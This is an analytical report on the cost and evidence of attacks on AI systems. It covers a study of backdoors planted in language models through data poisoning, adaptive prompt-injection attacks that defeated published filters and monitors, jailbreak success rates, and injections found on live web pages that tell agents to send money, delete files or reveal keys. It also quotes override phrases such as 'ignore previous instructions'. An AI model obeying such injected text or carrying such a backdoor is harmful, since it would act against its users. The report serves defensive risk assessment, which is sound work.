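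*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) reports a case in which robust training hardly helped against attacks but did not reduce accuracy. It tested models that rank accounts by risk, using a score that is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. An attack reduced the ordinary model's score from 0.735 to 0.658. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs that an attack has altered, raised the score under attack only to 0.666 and the score on unaltered data slightly, to 0.743. In that case *z* was below zero, so the company could adopt the new model for its accuracy alone, though it would gain little protection.

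Some methods offer certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input within a stated limit will alter the model's answer. *Position* (2025) argues that such guarantees are still far from ready for widespread use in securing real systems.

When the model is a security tool, lost accuracy can also mean lost protection. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an antivirus system, which can become worse at recognising new malware when it is hardened against deception. In the two-attacker example, a robust filter might similarly stop a few more adaptive attacks but let through more static ones, so the company should measure *z* separately on ordinary email and on known attacks.

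### Poisoning with 250 documents

Raff and colleagues call poisoning unrealistic partly because an attacker who has to alter a lot of data would do better to put the effort elsewhere. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker targeting a large language model may not have to alter much data.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times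 as much clean data as the smallest.

Earlier work assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Their 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the model's training data.

In fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to its job, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

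These results weaken the argument that poisoning takes too much effort, but they do not show that *p* is high. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and backdoors that are more useful to an attacker might need more documents. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in initial training survive the safety training that developers do before release.

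Signing the data would not stop this attack, because the web page is already poisoned when the developer collects and signs the data. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still poison the source, but think this would be much harder. That may be true for a company that trains a spam filter on its own labelled email, but a company that buys an assistant built on a large language model depends on what the model's developer did to filter the data and test for backdoors.

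### How much of the expected loss to spend

A firm that decides to buy robustness must also decide how much to spend. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) consider a threat that arises with probability *t*, succeeds with probability *v* and then costs the firm λ. The expected loss is *vt*λ. Spending *x* on security lowers the success probability from *v* to *S*(*x*, *v*), and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

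Gordon and Loeb solve this for two families of functions,

*S* = *v*/(α*x* + 1)^β and *S* = *v*^(α*x* + 1),

where α and β measure how much protection the spending buys. In both, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss (here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718). It is often much less. Take the first family with *t*λ at $400,000, *v* at 50%, α at 0.00001 and β at 1. The expected loss is $200,000, and the firm should spend $41,421, or 21% of it, which cuts the chance that an attack succeeds to 35%.

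In the second family, highly vulnerable systems are very expensive to protect. With the same α and *t*λ, spending is worthwhile only if *v* is between about 10% and about 70%. An assistant that follows almost every injected instruction might be above that range, and its owner would do better to redesign or withdraw it than to pay for slightly better filtering.

The 37% limit applies to a risk-neutral firm that makes one decision about one threat of fixed probability. Gordon and Loeb also exclude fixed costs and catastrophic losses, so the limit is a poor guide for a power company or for anyone considering a redesign with a large upfront cost.

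Mathematicians have since extended Gordon and Loeb's result to many other functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, but the result does not hold for every function. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) constructed functions that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and justify spending almost 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed a condition on how smoothly the benefits of spending decline, the share could approach 100%. His examples start from threats that a firm can eliminate by spending enough. A deterministic defence resembles these examples more than Gordon and Loeb's two families of functions, in which some risk always remains.

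The limit also fails when attackers respond to the defence. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and earns the attacker the same amount, and each attempt costs $10,000. If attempts initially succeed less than about 80% of the time, the defender should spend enough to deter the attacker completely. By their formulas, this takes about $24,000 when the initial success rate is 50%, and about $90,000 when it is just below 80%. Above 80%, the defender should spend nothing. Spending an amount in between is worse than the better of these two choices, because a partial defence encourages the attacker to try harder. A company facing such an attacker should therefore be wary of paying a lot for a moderately better filter, though a cheap one may still be worth having against static attacks.

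All these calculations take the potential loss as given, but a company can also reduce it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides how widely to deploy an AI system as well as how much to spend on protecting it. The expected loss is

α/(α + *d*) × λα*a*,

where α is now the extent of deployment, *d* is security spending, λ is the severity of a breach and *a* is the authority that the system has, such as access to data and permission to act. Wider deployment makes a breach both more likely and more damaging. If α and *d* start out equal, doubling α alone multiplies the expected loss by about 2.7.

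Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more authority before they have adequate controls. When breaches are expensive, a more capable system can then lead a firm to deploy AI less, because the added risk outweighs the added productivity. This does not happen if the firm limits each system to the data and permissions that its task requires.

In Choi's formula, halving the system's authority halves the expected loss, whatever the value of *p*. For example, if the email assistant can open only the message it is summarising, rather than the whole mailbox, an attacker who gets past the filter has much less to steal.

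## Laboratory tests of defences against adaptive attackers

Developers usually test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, instead tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

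The same thing had already happened in research on image classifiers. Researchers kept publishing defences against images with small, deliberate alterations, and others kept breaking them with variants of known attacks. Training on a fixed set of altered images also failed. The training that gave real robustness generated new attacks as the model learned.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

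The percentages in the table are success rates for automated adaptive attacks. Those for the four filters come from tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

| Type of defence | How it works | Defences and attack success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text in the prompt keeps the model on its task | Spotlighting (over 95%), Prompt Sandwiching (over 95%), RPO (98%) |
| Training | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers (100%), StruQ (every case), MetaSecAlign (96%) |
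| Filtering | A separate classifier checks what goes into or comes out of the model | Protect AI (90%), PromptGuard (94%), Model Armor (90%), PIGuard (71%) |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden check looks for signs that outside text has taken control | Data Sentinel (every case), MELON (95%) |

MetaSecAlign's developers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks with its own fixed prompt injections. An adaptive search raised the attack success rate to 96% in the same setting.

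MELON, a defence against prompt injection, relies on the attacker not knowing how it works. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside text must have caused it. Attacks not designed to evade MELON still succeeded 76% of the time against one model. An attacker who knew the method could write injections that took effect only in the first run, and these succeeded 95% of the time.

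All the attacks repeat one loop: propose some attempts, score them, keep the best and use those to propose more. There were four families:

- **Gradient attacks** use the model's parameters to calculate which changes in wording bring it closer to the response the attacker wants.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for the ones that score well.
- **Search** has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, while a program maintains a varied pool of them.
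- **Human attackers** do all of this by hand.

The query budgets were modest. The search could make up to 800 queries for each scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The reinforcement-learning attack ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. Gradient attacks need more queries. The best-known method sends 512 at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, and Nasr and colleagues used it only against RPO. Someone who emails the company's assistant every ten minutes for a week makes more attempts than the search did, but would get much less feedback, because the search also received each filter's confidence score.

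The researchers tested human attacks in a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Together they beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

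That comparison favours the humans, because up to 500 people worked on each scenario. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. For a company facing one skilled opponent, the 100% is therefore not that opponent's chance of success.

### How much the defences added

The next table gives AgentDojo results for the seven defences that Nasr and colleagues added to general-purpose models. "Attempts" is the median number of attempts before the first success, excluding scenarios in which the search failed.

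| Defence | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
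| MELON | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |

Switching from Gemini 2.5 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini reduced attack success more than adding any defence except PIGuard. But PIGuard also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, which few companies would accept.

AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A buyer who relied on that test would have seen no need for a defence and no difference between the seven tested. The adaptive search showed that the undefended model was vulnerable in three out of four scenarios, and that some defences helped while others did nothing. Nasr and colleagues expect that a search with a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini more often.

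The tests did not include agents that fix their plan of action before reading any outside text, because an injection cannot change the plan and so would fail in most of the scenarios. The results therefore apply to probabilistic defences and do not show that every defence fails. But planning ahead only works for some tasks. An assistant can plan how to summarise today's email without reading it, but not how to "do whatever Anna asks in her last message".

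### Attackers with full access

A smaller study had reached a similar result seven months earlier. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, gave attackers the parameters of both the agent and its defence. They tested eight defences on agents built from two small models, using 100 cases of injections designed to cause direct harm or steal data. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence.

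One of the agents obeyed only 9% of ordinary injections even without a defence, so it would have looked fairly safe in a static test. A classifier flagged 61% of the ordinary injections, but only between 1% and 10% once the attacker tuned the text to fool both the classifier and the agent.

These figures matter most to a company that runs an open-weight model behind a publicly available filter. The models tested were small and old by current standards, and the study did not measure how much each defence interfered with normal work.

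### What attackers learn from each attempt

Most attackers have to learn from the target's replies. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had language models attack one another in 21 simulated tasks. On the first attempt, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 7.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they were still rising when the test stopped.

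The researchers ran a control on three of the tasks to test whether having more tries explained some of that increase. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, but in none when they had no record of them. On those tasks, learning from earlier attempts mattered far more than having more tries.

Memory helps the defender too. In another control, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defending model started afresh each time, but in 17 of 54 when it had access to the earlier attempts. An email assistant that handles each message without access to earlier ones is easier to attack for the same reason.

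Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks without changing them. The attacks worked again 67% of the time on the model they had originally succeeded against, but only 12% of the time on the other two. An attacker practising in private therefore does much better with a copy of the same product than with a substitute. One large exception was that attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

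Opus and Gemini had opposite weaknesses, which the average rates don't show. In a task that required the model to protect a password, attackers beat Opus in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in three. When the attack was a forged change to a reviewer's score, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 and Opus in none. Adding a paragraph of instructions to trust the original task over later additions cut attackers' success on the forgery task from 13 in 45 to zero, but left it at 18 in 45 on the password task. A company choosing between these models would need to know which failure would do it more harm.

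The AI4I jailbreak tests also give reason for caution about model versions. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used automated attackers to make 7,826 kinds of harmful request to three of Anthropic's models. The table shows how often two of the attack methods worked.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that adapts to replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
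| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst on both. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the results are not fully comparable, but a buyer cannot assume that a good result for one version will hold for the next.

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from replying less often. It replied to only 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models replied, the adaptive search succeeded about 10% of the time against both. Refusing to engage prevents harm, but a model can also score well by refusing so often that it turns away legitimate users.

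The number of judges required to agree made an even bigger difference. Five other models assessed each apparent success, and Franco counted it if at least four agreed that the reply was harmful. By that standard, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was 5.8% across the two methods combined. It would have been 10.4% if one judge had been enough, and 1.4% if all five had needed to agree.

### Where defences held up better

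Defences looked more effective in Microsoft's email contest. In its main phase, 621 registered participants made 370,724 submissions, of which under 1% got past the defence and made the assistant send the required message. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that disguising an attack tends to weaken it. Of the emails that the defences flagged, 19% made the assistant try to send something, compared with 4% of those that were not flagged.

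Because teams could fail as often as they liked, the researchers also counted how many of the teams that attempted a challenge eventually solved it. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini when the injected email had to steal a figure from another message:

| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| Detector that reads the model's internal activity | 44% |
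| Second language model as judge | 32% |
| All of these together | 17% |

In a second phase, with improved defences and a blocklist of earlier attacks, nobody beat GPT-4o mini when it had all the defences together. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined, and conclude that stacking filters does not solve the problem.

Both results can be right, because the attackers had different feedback. Contestants could not see the assistant's output or the exact names of its tools, while the automated search received the agent's responses and each filter's score. The contestants were closer to an outsider who emails a company's assistant and gets no reply, and the search was closer to someone who has bought the same product and is practising on it. Stacked filters may stop the outsider for a long time yet give little protection against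 the buyer. The contest's second phase was also smaller, with 90,916 submissions spread over 24 challenges, so its perfect result is weaker evidence than it sounds.

The contest emails are also a harder static test than standard benchmarks. Attacks from those benchmarks succeed against MetaSecAlign less than 5% of the time, but old contest emails, resent unchanged, succeeded 32% of the time. For GPT-5, the rates were at most 0.2% and about 23%. Standard benchmarks use a few templates, whereas many contest emails read like ordinary office mail.

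### When training on more attacks helps less

Variety matters in training as well. Developers often harden an agent by running an automated attack tool against it and training it on the attacks that succeed. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a case where a tool that found more attacks did not produce a stronger agent.

The researchers ran two attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. One tool succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. The other succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a copy of the model on each collection of attacks, and tested both copies against three attack methods absent from both collections. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection on 47.5% of the test tasks, and the other copy on 27.5%.

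The likely reason is that once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it tends to reuse the trick in new words. Both tools reward variety, but mostly in wording, and one could earn the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The agent may then train on thousands of versions of a few tricks and remain vulnerable to others.

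The test had only 40 tasks, of which the agent trained on the larger collection was hijacked on 19 and the other agent on 11. The larger collection also produced the weaker agent in two of the three other comparisons, but by only one or two tasks, and in the third it produced the stronger one. Both trained copies improved on the untrained model, though surprisingly the one with more training examples improved less. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, explains that the researchers picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten the untrained model on them.

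He and colleagues propose rewarding the attack tool for finding new techniques and training the agent to check each action against the user's request. Attackers then had about 250 tries at each of 40 tasks and succeeded on at most 10% of them. The hardened Qwen model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, whereas standard training had cut another model's completion rate from 40% to as little as 15%. These results are promising, but they come from the defence's designers, as did the near-zero attack success rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned.

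### What happens when the attacker learns the layers

Attackers vary widely in how much they know about a defence. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, measured how quickly an antivirus system modelled on commercial ones weakens as attackers learn more about it. The system has three layers. The first compares each file with signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware. The second is a model that analyses the file without running it, and the third is a slower model that analyses what the file does when run in a simulated computer.

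The researchers altered 700 malicious files without changing how they worked. In the most robust version of the system, signatures alone stopped about 75% of the altered files when the attacker did not know the signatures, and about 25% when the attacker did. Padding a file with harmless content to fool the second layer can accidentally make it match a signature, which an attacker who has the list of signatures can avoid.

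Secrecy was therefore worth a lot, but it would be hard to keep. Antivirus products often store their signatures on the user's machine, where an attacker can extract them, though a vendor can replace the signatures after a leak.

The most robust version was the slowest, averaging four seconds or more per file, because it sent every file that looked harmless to the third layer. Letting the second layer decide the cases it was confident about made the system roughly ten times faster. One such version still caught about 96% of ordinary malware with around 1% false alarms, so a buyer who looked only at standard accuracy figures would see little difference. But an attacker who fooled the second layer in that version could often skip the third, and the third layer stopped almost none of the altered files that did reach it. The tests did not include a direct attack on the whole system, so its real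 robustness may be lower than they suggest.

### How to read a robustness claim

Suppose a vendor tells the company with the email assistant that its filter blocks 99.5% of 10,000 prompt injections. The company should ask how many different techniques those 10,000 contain, since they could all be rewordings of the same five. It should also ask whether anyone wrote new attacks after seeing the filter. If nobody did, the figure measures only baseline protection.

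In a strong adaptive test, the attackers know the defence and also learn from its responses. A test described as adaptive may include only one of these. Franco's attackers, for example, revised their prompts but knew nothing about the models' safeguards.

The number of attempts and what the attacker saw after each one matter as much. The table lists these conditions for five of the studies.

| Study | What the attacker saw | Attempts per target | Result |
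|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, search | Agent's responses and any filter's score | Up to 800 | 71% to 99% against added defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| He and colleagues | Agent's actions and whether the attack worked | About 250 | At most 10% against their own defence |
| Franco, repeated rewriting | Text of the reply | Up to 96 | 7.7% against Opus 4.8 |
| Jain and colleagues | Model's reply and whether the attack worked | Up to 15 | 7.9% to 16.8% |
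| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Which steps of the attack worked, but not the output | No limit | 17% of teams beat all the defences together |

The percentages in the last column are not a sound basis for ranking products, because the tasks, models and definitions of success all differ, and each percentage means little without the columns before it. A buyer can also ask for the success rate at several levels of attacker effort. More of the same effort will probably add little if the rate has levelled off, as it usually did for the search after 100 to 200 queries. If the rate is still rising, as it was after 15 attempts in the tests by Jain and colleagues, the reported figure is only a minimum.

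The company should then check that the vendor measured blocked attacks and false alarms at the same setting, on the version being sold. The company should also check who carried out the attacks. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to try to break their own defences and to make it easy for others to try. Even a good test that finds no weakness shows only that those attackers failed with that budget.

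None of these studies show whether anyone will spend that effort on the company's assistant. Attacking is easier in a laboratory, where attempts are cheap, results are immediate, nobody blocks the attacker's account, and a stolen file doesn't have to be turned into money. The plumbing wholesaler and the law firm could buy the same assistant, with the same test results, and still need different levels of protection.

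The tests do help a company estimate one part of the attacker's profit calculation, the cost of a successful attack. If a search needs a median of 14 tries to get past Spotlighting, the defence adds almost nothing to that cost, and the company has to rely on being unattractive to attackers or on limiting what the assistant can do.

### Whether weak filters are worth having

A filter that adaptive attackers can beat may still be worth using. Nasr and colleagues call detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence, because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks. The email contest suggests that they can also catch many attacks by people who know which defences they face and are trying to win money. In the main phase, about 24,400 submissions made the assistant send exactly the message the attacker wanted, and the defences flagged about 21,400 of them, or 88%.

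The objection is that a good score on known attacks gives the buyer false confidence. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. The 88% figure also offers little reassurance to a company facing one determined opponent, since about 3,000 submissions got through.

False confidence in a filter does harm when it leads a company to take more risks. A company that buys a filter and changes nothing else is safer than before, provided the filter does not block too much legitimate mail. But if the company trusts the filter's score enough to let the assistant open every mailbox and write to outsiders, it may end up worse off, because the attacks that get through can do far more harm. The company can avoid this by assuming that some injections will get past the filter when it decides what the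 assistant may do, and still buying the filter if it is cheap enough.

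## Attacks observed on deployed systems

Laboratory tests show how much effort it takes to break a defence, but not whether anyone makes that effort. To find out, researchers have searched public web pages, email traffic and the records of security companies. Most of the attacks they found were crude and copied, which fits Herley's view that most organisations mainly face scalable attacks. But these searches find crude attacks much more easily than sophisticated ones.

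### Hidden instructions on public web pages

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers first looked for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by whether it fitted the rest of its page, and people checked the results.

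Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an order to change the tone of a summary. Some site owners wanted AI assistants to add context or promote their business, and others wanted to keep assistants away. One injection was meant to lure AI agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but Google thought most of the people behind them were experimenting or joking. It found little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

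Google repeated the scan on different months of the archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a colleague searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed prompt injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two services that scan the internet for exposed machines supplied further cases, for a total of 15,387 injections.

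| Apparent aim | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

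(Some injections have more than one aim.)

Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections, so a filter that recognised those templates would stop nearly all of them. The people writing the injections also seem slow to change their methods. About two-thirds of the year-old page copies the researchers found already contained an injection. In 78% of cases, the injection came from the website's operator rather than from someone posting on another person's site.

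The injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 of the affected pages in four formats and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small open models were the most vulnerable. They followed it 8% of the time when given the page as plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was invisible to human readers. Closed commercial models followed it 0.6% of the time across all formats. In six trials, a model's response included a warning about the injection but still followed it.

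In the same week as Google's report, Sewani concluded more alarmingly in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that attackers are already using prompt injection as a weapon across the open web. The conclusion is based on ten examples that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. One contained step-by-step instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Another contained a command to delete what looked like a backup folder, and a third contained a request for a secret API key, which gives software access to a service.

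Google and Sewani disagree mainly about intent, which is hard to judge from the text alone. The page with a request for an API key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise, so it may be part of a puzzle. Another of the ten pages instructs the AI to write a poem about corn and not to answer questions. The PayPal instruction is harder to read as harmless, but neither Google nor Sewani reports a case in which an agent followed the instructions on one of these pages and someone lost money.

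Counts of injections can also make a practice look more common than it is. Sewani describes hidden text that redirects users to a chosen website as one of the most widespread patterns. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 copies of a template that does this, but all were on one website.

### Ordinary businesses as attackers

Microsoft (2026) found a scalable attack with a clear commercial motive. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. In the cases Microsoft collected, the prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant saves that instruction in its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations on other topics.

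Microsoft researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory" supply the code for the buttons.

A company installs the button once and then spends almost nothing on each additional visitor. It also does not need money mules, because the customers the assistant sends pay in the usual way.

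These prompts are also hard to filter. The link puts the text where the user would normally type, so a defence that separates the user's instructions from outside content may treat it as the user's own request. A scan for the phrase "ignore previous instructions" would miss a polite request to remember a firm as a good source for citations.

Microsoft counted attempts to change assistants' memory, not how many succeeded. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary businesses will try to manipulate AI systems when it costs almost nothing, but weaker evidence that they succeed.

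### Simple tricks against phishing detectors

The view that real attackers prefer simple methods is older than these assistants. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) contrasted the gradient attacks that many researchers study with the attacks that companies face. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

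They then looked at a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about 9,174 of the pages that imitated the 40 most popular targets. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these before they had 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to confuse it. These were the most common tricks:

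| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping images | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |

Anyone with an image editor can do these things, and phishers have used similar tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out that some attackers used gradients, because a blurred logo looks much the same whether the attacker calculated the blur or guessed it. They conclude only that an attacker with an easy method that works has little reason to use a harder one.

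A more important limitation is that all 100 pages came from those the detector could not classify with confidence. Analysts would not have reviewed a phishing page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence, so the sample leaves out the most successful evasions.

Facebook's defences against spam also prioritise mass attacks. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Classifiers examine the content of a post only after these three layers. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, so learns little from each failure.

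People still use the 2022 findings to argue against expensive defences. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites them in discussing network intrusion detection systems, where it argues that defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit because an outsider cannot see the model's gradients or freely query it.

That is a good reason not to pay for a defence that stops only gradient attacks. But baseline protection may not be enough, because a simple attack can be adaptive. Apruzzese and colleagues note that a phisher could subscribe to the security product and wait to see whether it blocks a page. If it does, the phisher could crop the logo, then blur it if the page is blocked again, adapting to the defence without calculating anything. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a similar point about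 malware, that an attacker without gradients could do much the same by trying random changes and keeping the best. The human contestants Nasr and colleagues recruited had no gradients either, and together they beat every challenge.

### Signs of more capable attackers

More recent evidence suggests that it is becoming cheaper for attackers to keep trying. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using AI agents to break into ordinary computer systems, not attacking AI models. They ran security-testing software with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these tools, Artex.

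The NCSC stressed that the agents did not exploit new kinds of weakness or give typical attackers new capabilities. But it also said that they search exhaustively, learn instantly from their failures and are cheap to run at scale. Such attacks are both adaptive and scalable. Herley's argument that there are too few criminals to attack every target is weaker if one criminal can run hundreds of agents.

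The agents were noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. It added that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. An organisation should therefore probably fix known weaknesses before it pays for a more robust model.

A week later, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, and the test contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. This laboratory result indicates what attackers may soon be able to do rather than what they are doing now.

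Some attackers already have a good reason to put effort into prompt injection. An advertiser, for example, profits directly if an AI reviewer approves an ad that breaks the rules. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that in March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described what it believed was the first observed case of prompt injection being used to get such an ad approved.

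### Why good attacks are hard to count

A scan can find only the kinds of attack its designers know to look for. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tell the model directly to abandon its task, but many of their search phrases were themselves orders to do so. A subtler injection, such as a false statement about a supplier's bank details, would not have matched. The researchers say they may also have missed disguised text, injections in languages other than English and instructions inside images, and they present their total as a lower bound.

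Suppose, hypothetically, that the web contains 10,000 copied injections and 100 tailored ones, and that a scan finds 80% of the copied ones but only 1% of the tailored ones. It would find 8,000 copied injections and one tailored one, so tailored injections would seem to make up about one in 8,000 of the total when they actually make up about one in 100. If the number of tailored injections doubled, the scan would find only one more on average.

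A website can also hide an injection from scanners by showing it only to certain AI agents. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited the pages in January 2026, they no longer found about a third of the injections in the pages' visible structure. They tried to distinguish pages that had changed from pages that showed automated visitors different content, but say these cases remain ambiguous.

Public web pages are only one route for attacks. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login, which excludes most social media, and it contains no private email or shared documents. It would therefore miss an attacker who spends a week emailing one company's assistant. Microsoft's study covered email, but it looked only for links that open an AI assistant.

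Victims may not notice a successful attack. If a prompt injection makes an employee's email assistant leave one message out of a summary, the employee has no reason to report anything. Failed attacks are more visible, because a filter that blocks a message also records it.

Even attacks that come to light take time to appear in official assessments. When the NCSC launched its annual report on 3 November 2026, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the growing number of weaknesses AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. A company that waits for official figures before strengthening its defences could therefore be months late.

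### What an organisation can infer

Field data are most useful for estimating the risk from static attacks. Suppose the plumbing wholesaler's assistant reads 1,000 web pages a day. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection, the assistant will meet one about every four months. If it obeys 1.6% of them, it will follow one about every 22 years, and most of those would only make it produce nonsense. A vendor with 10,000 such customers would see slightly more than one successful injection a day, so it has a much stronger reason to filter out the known templates.

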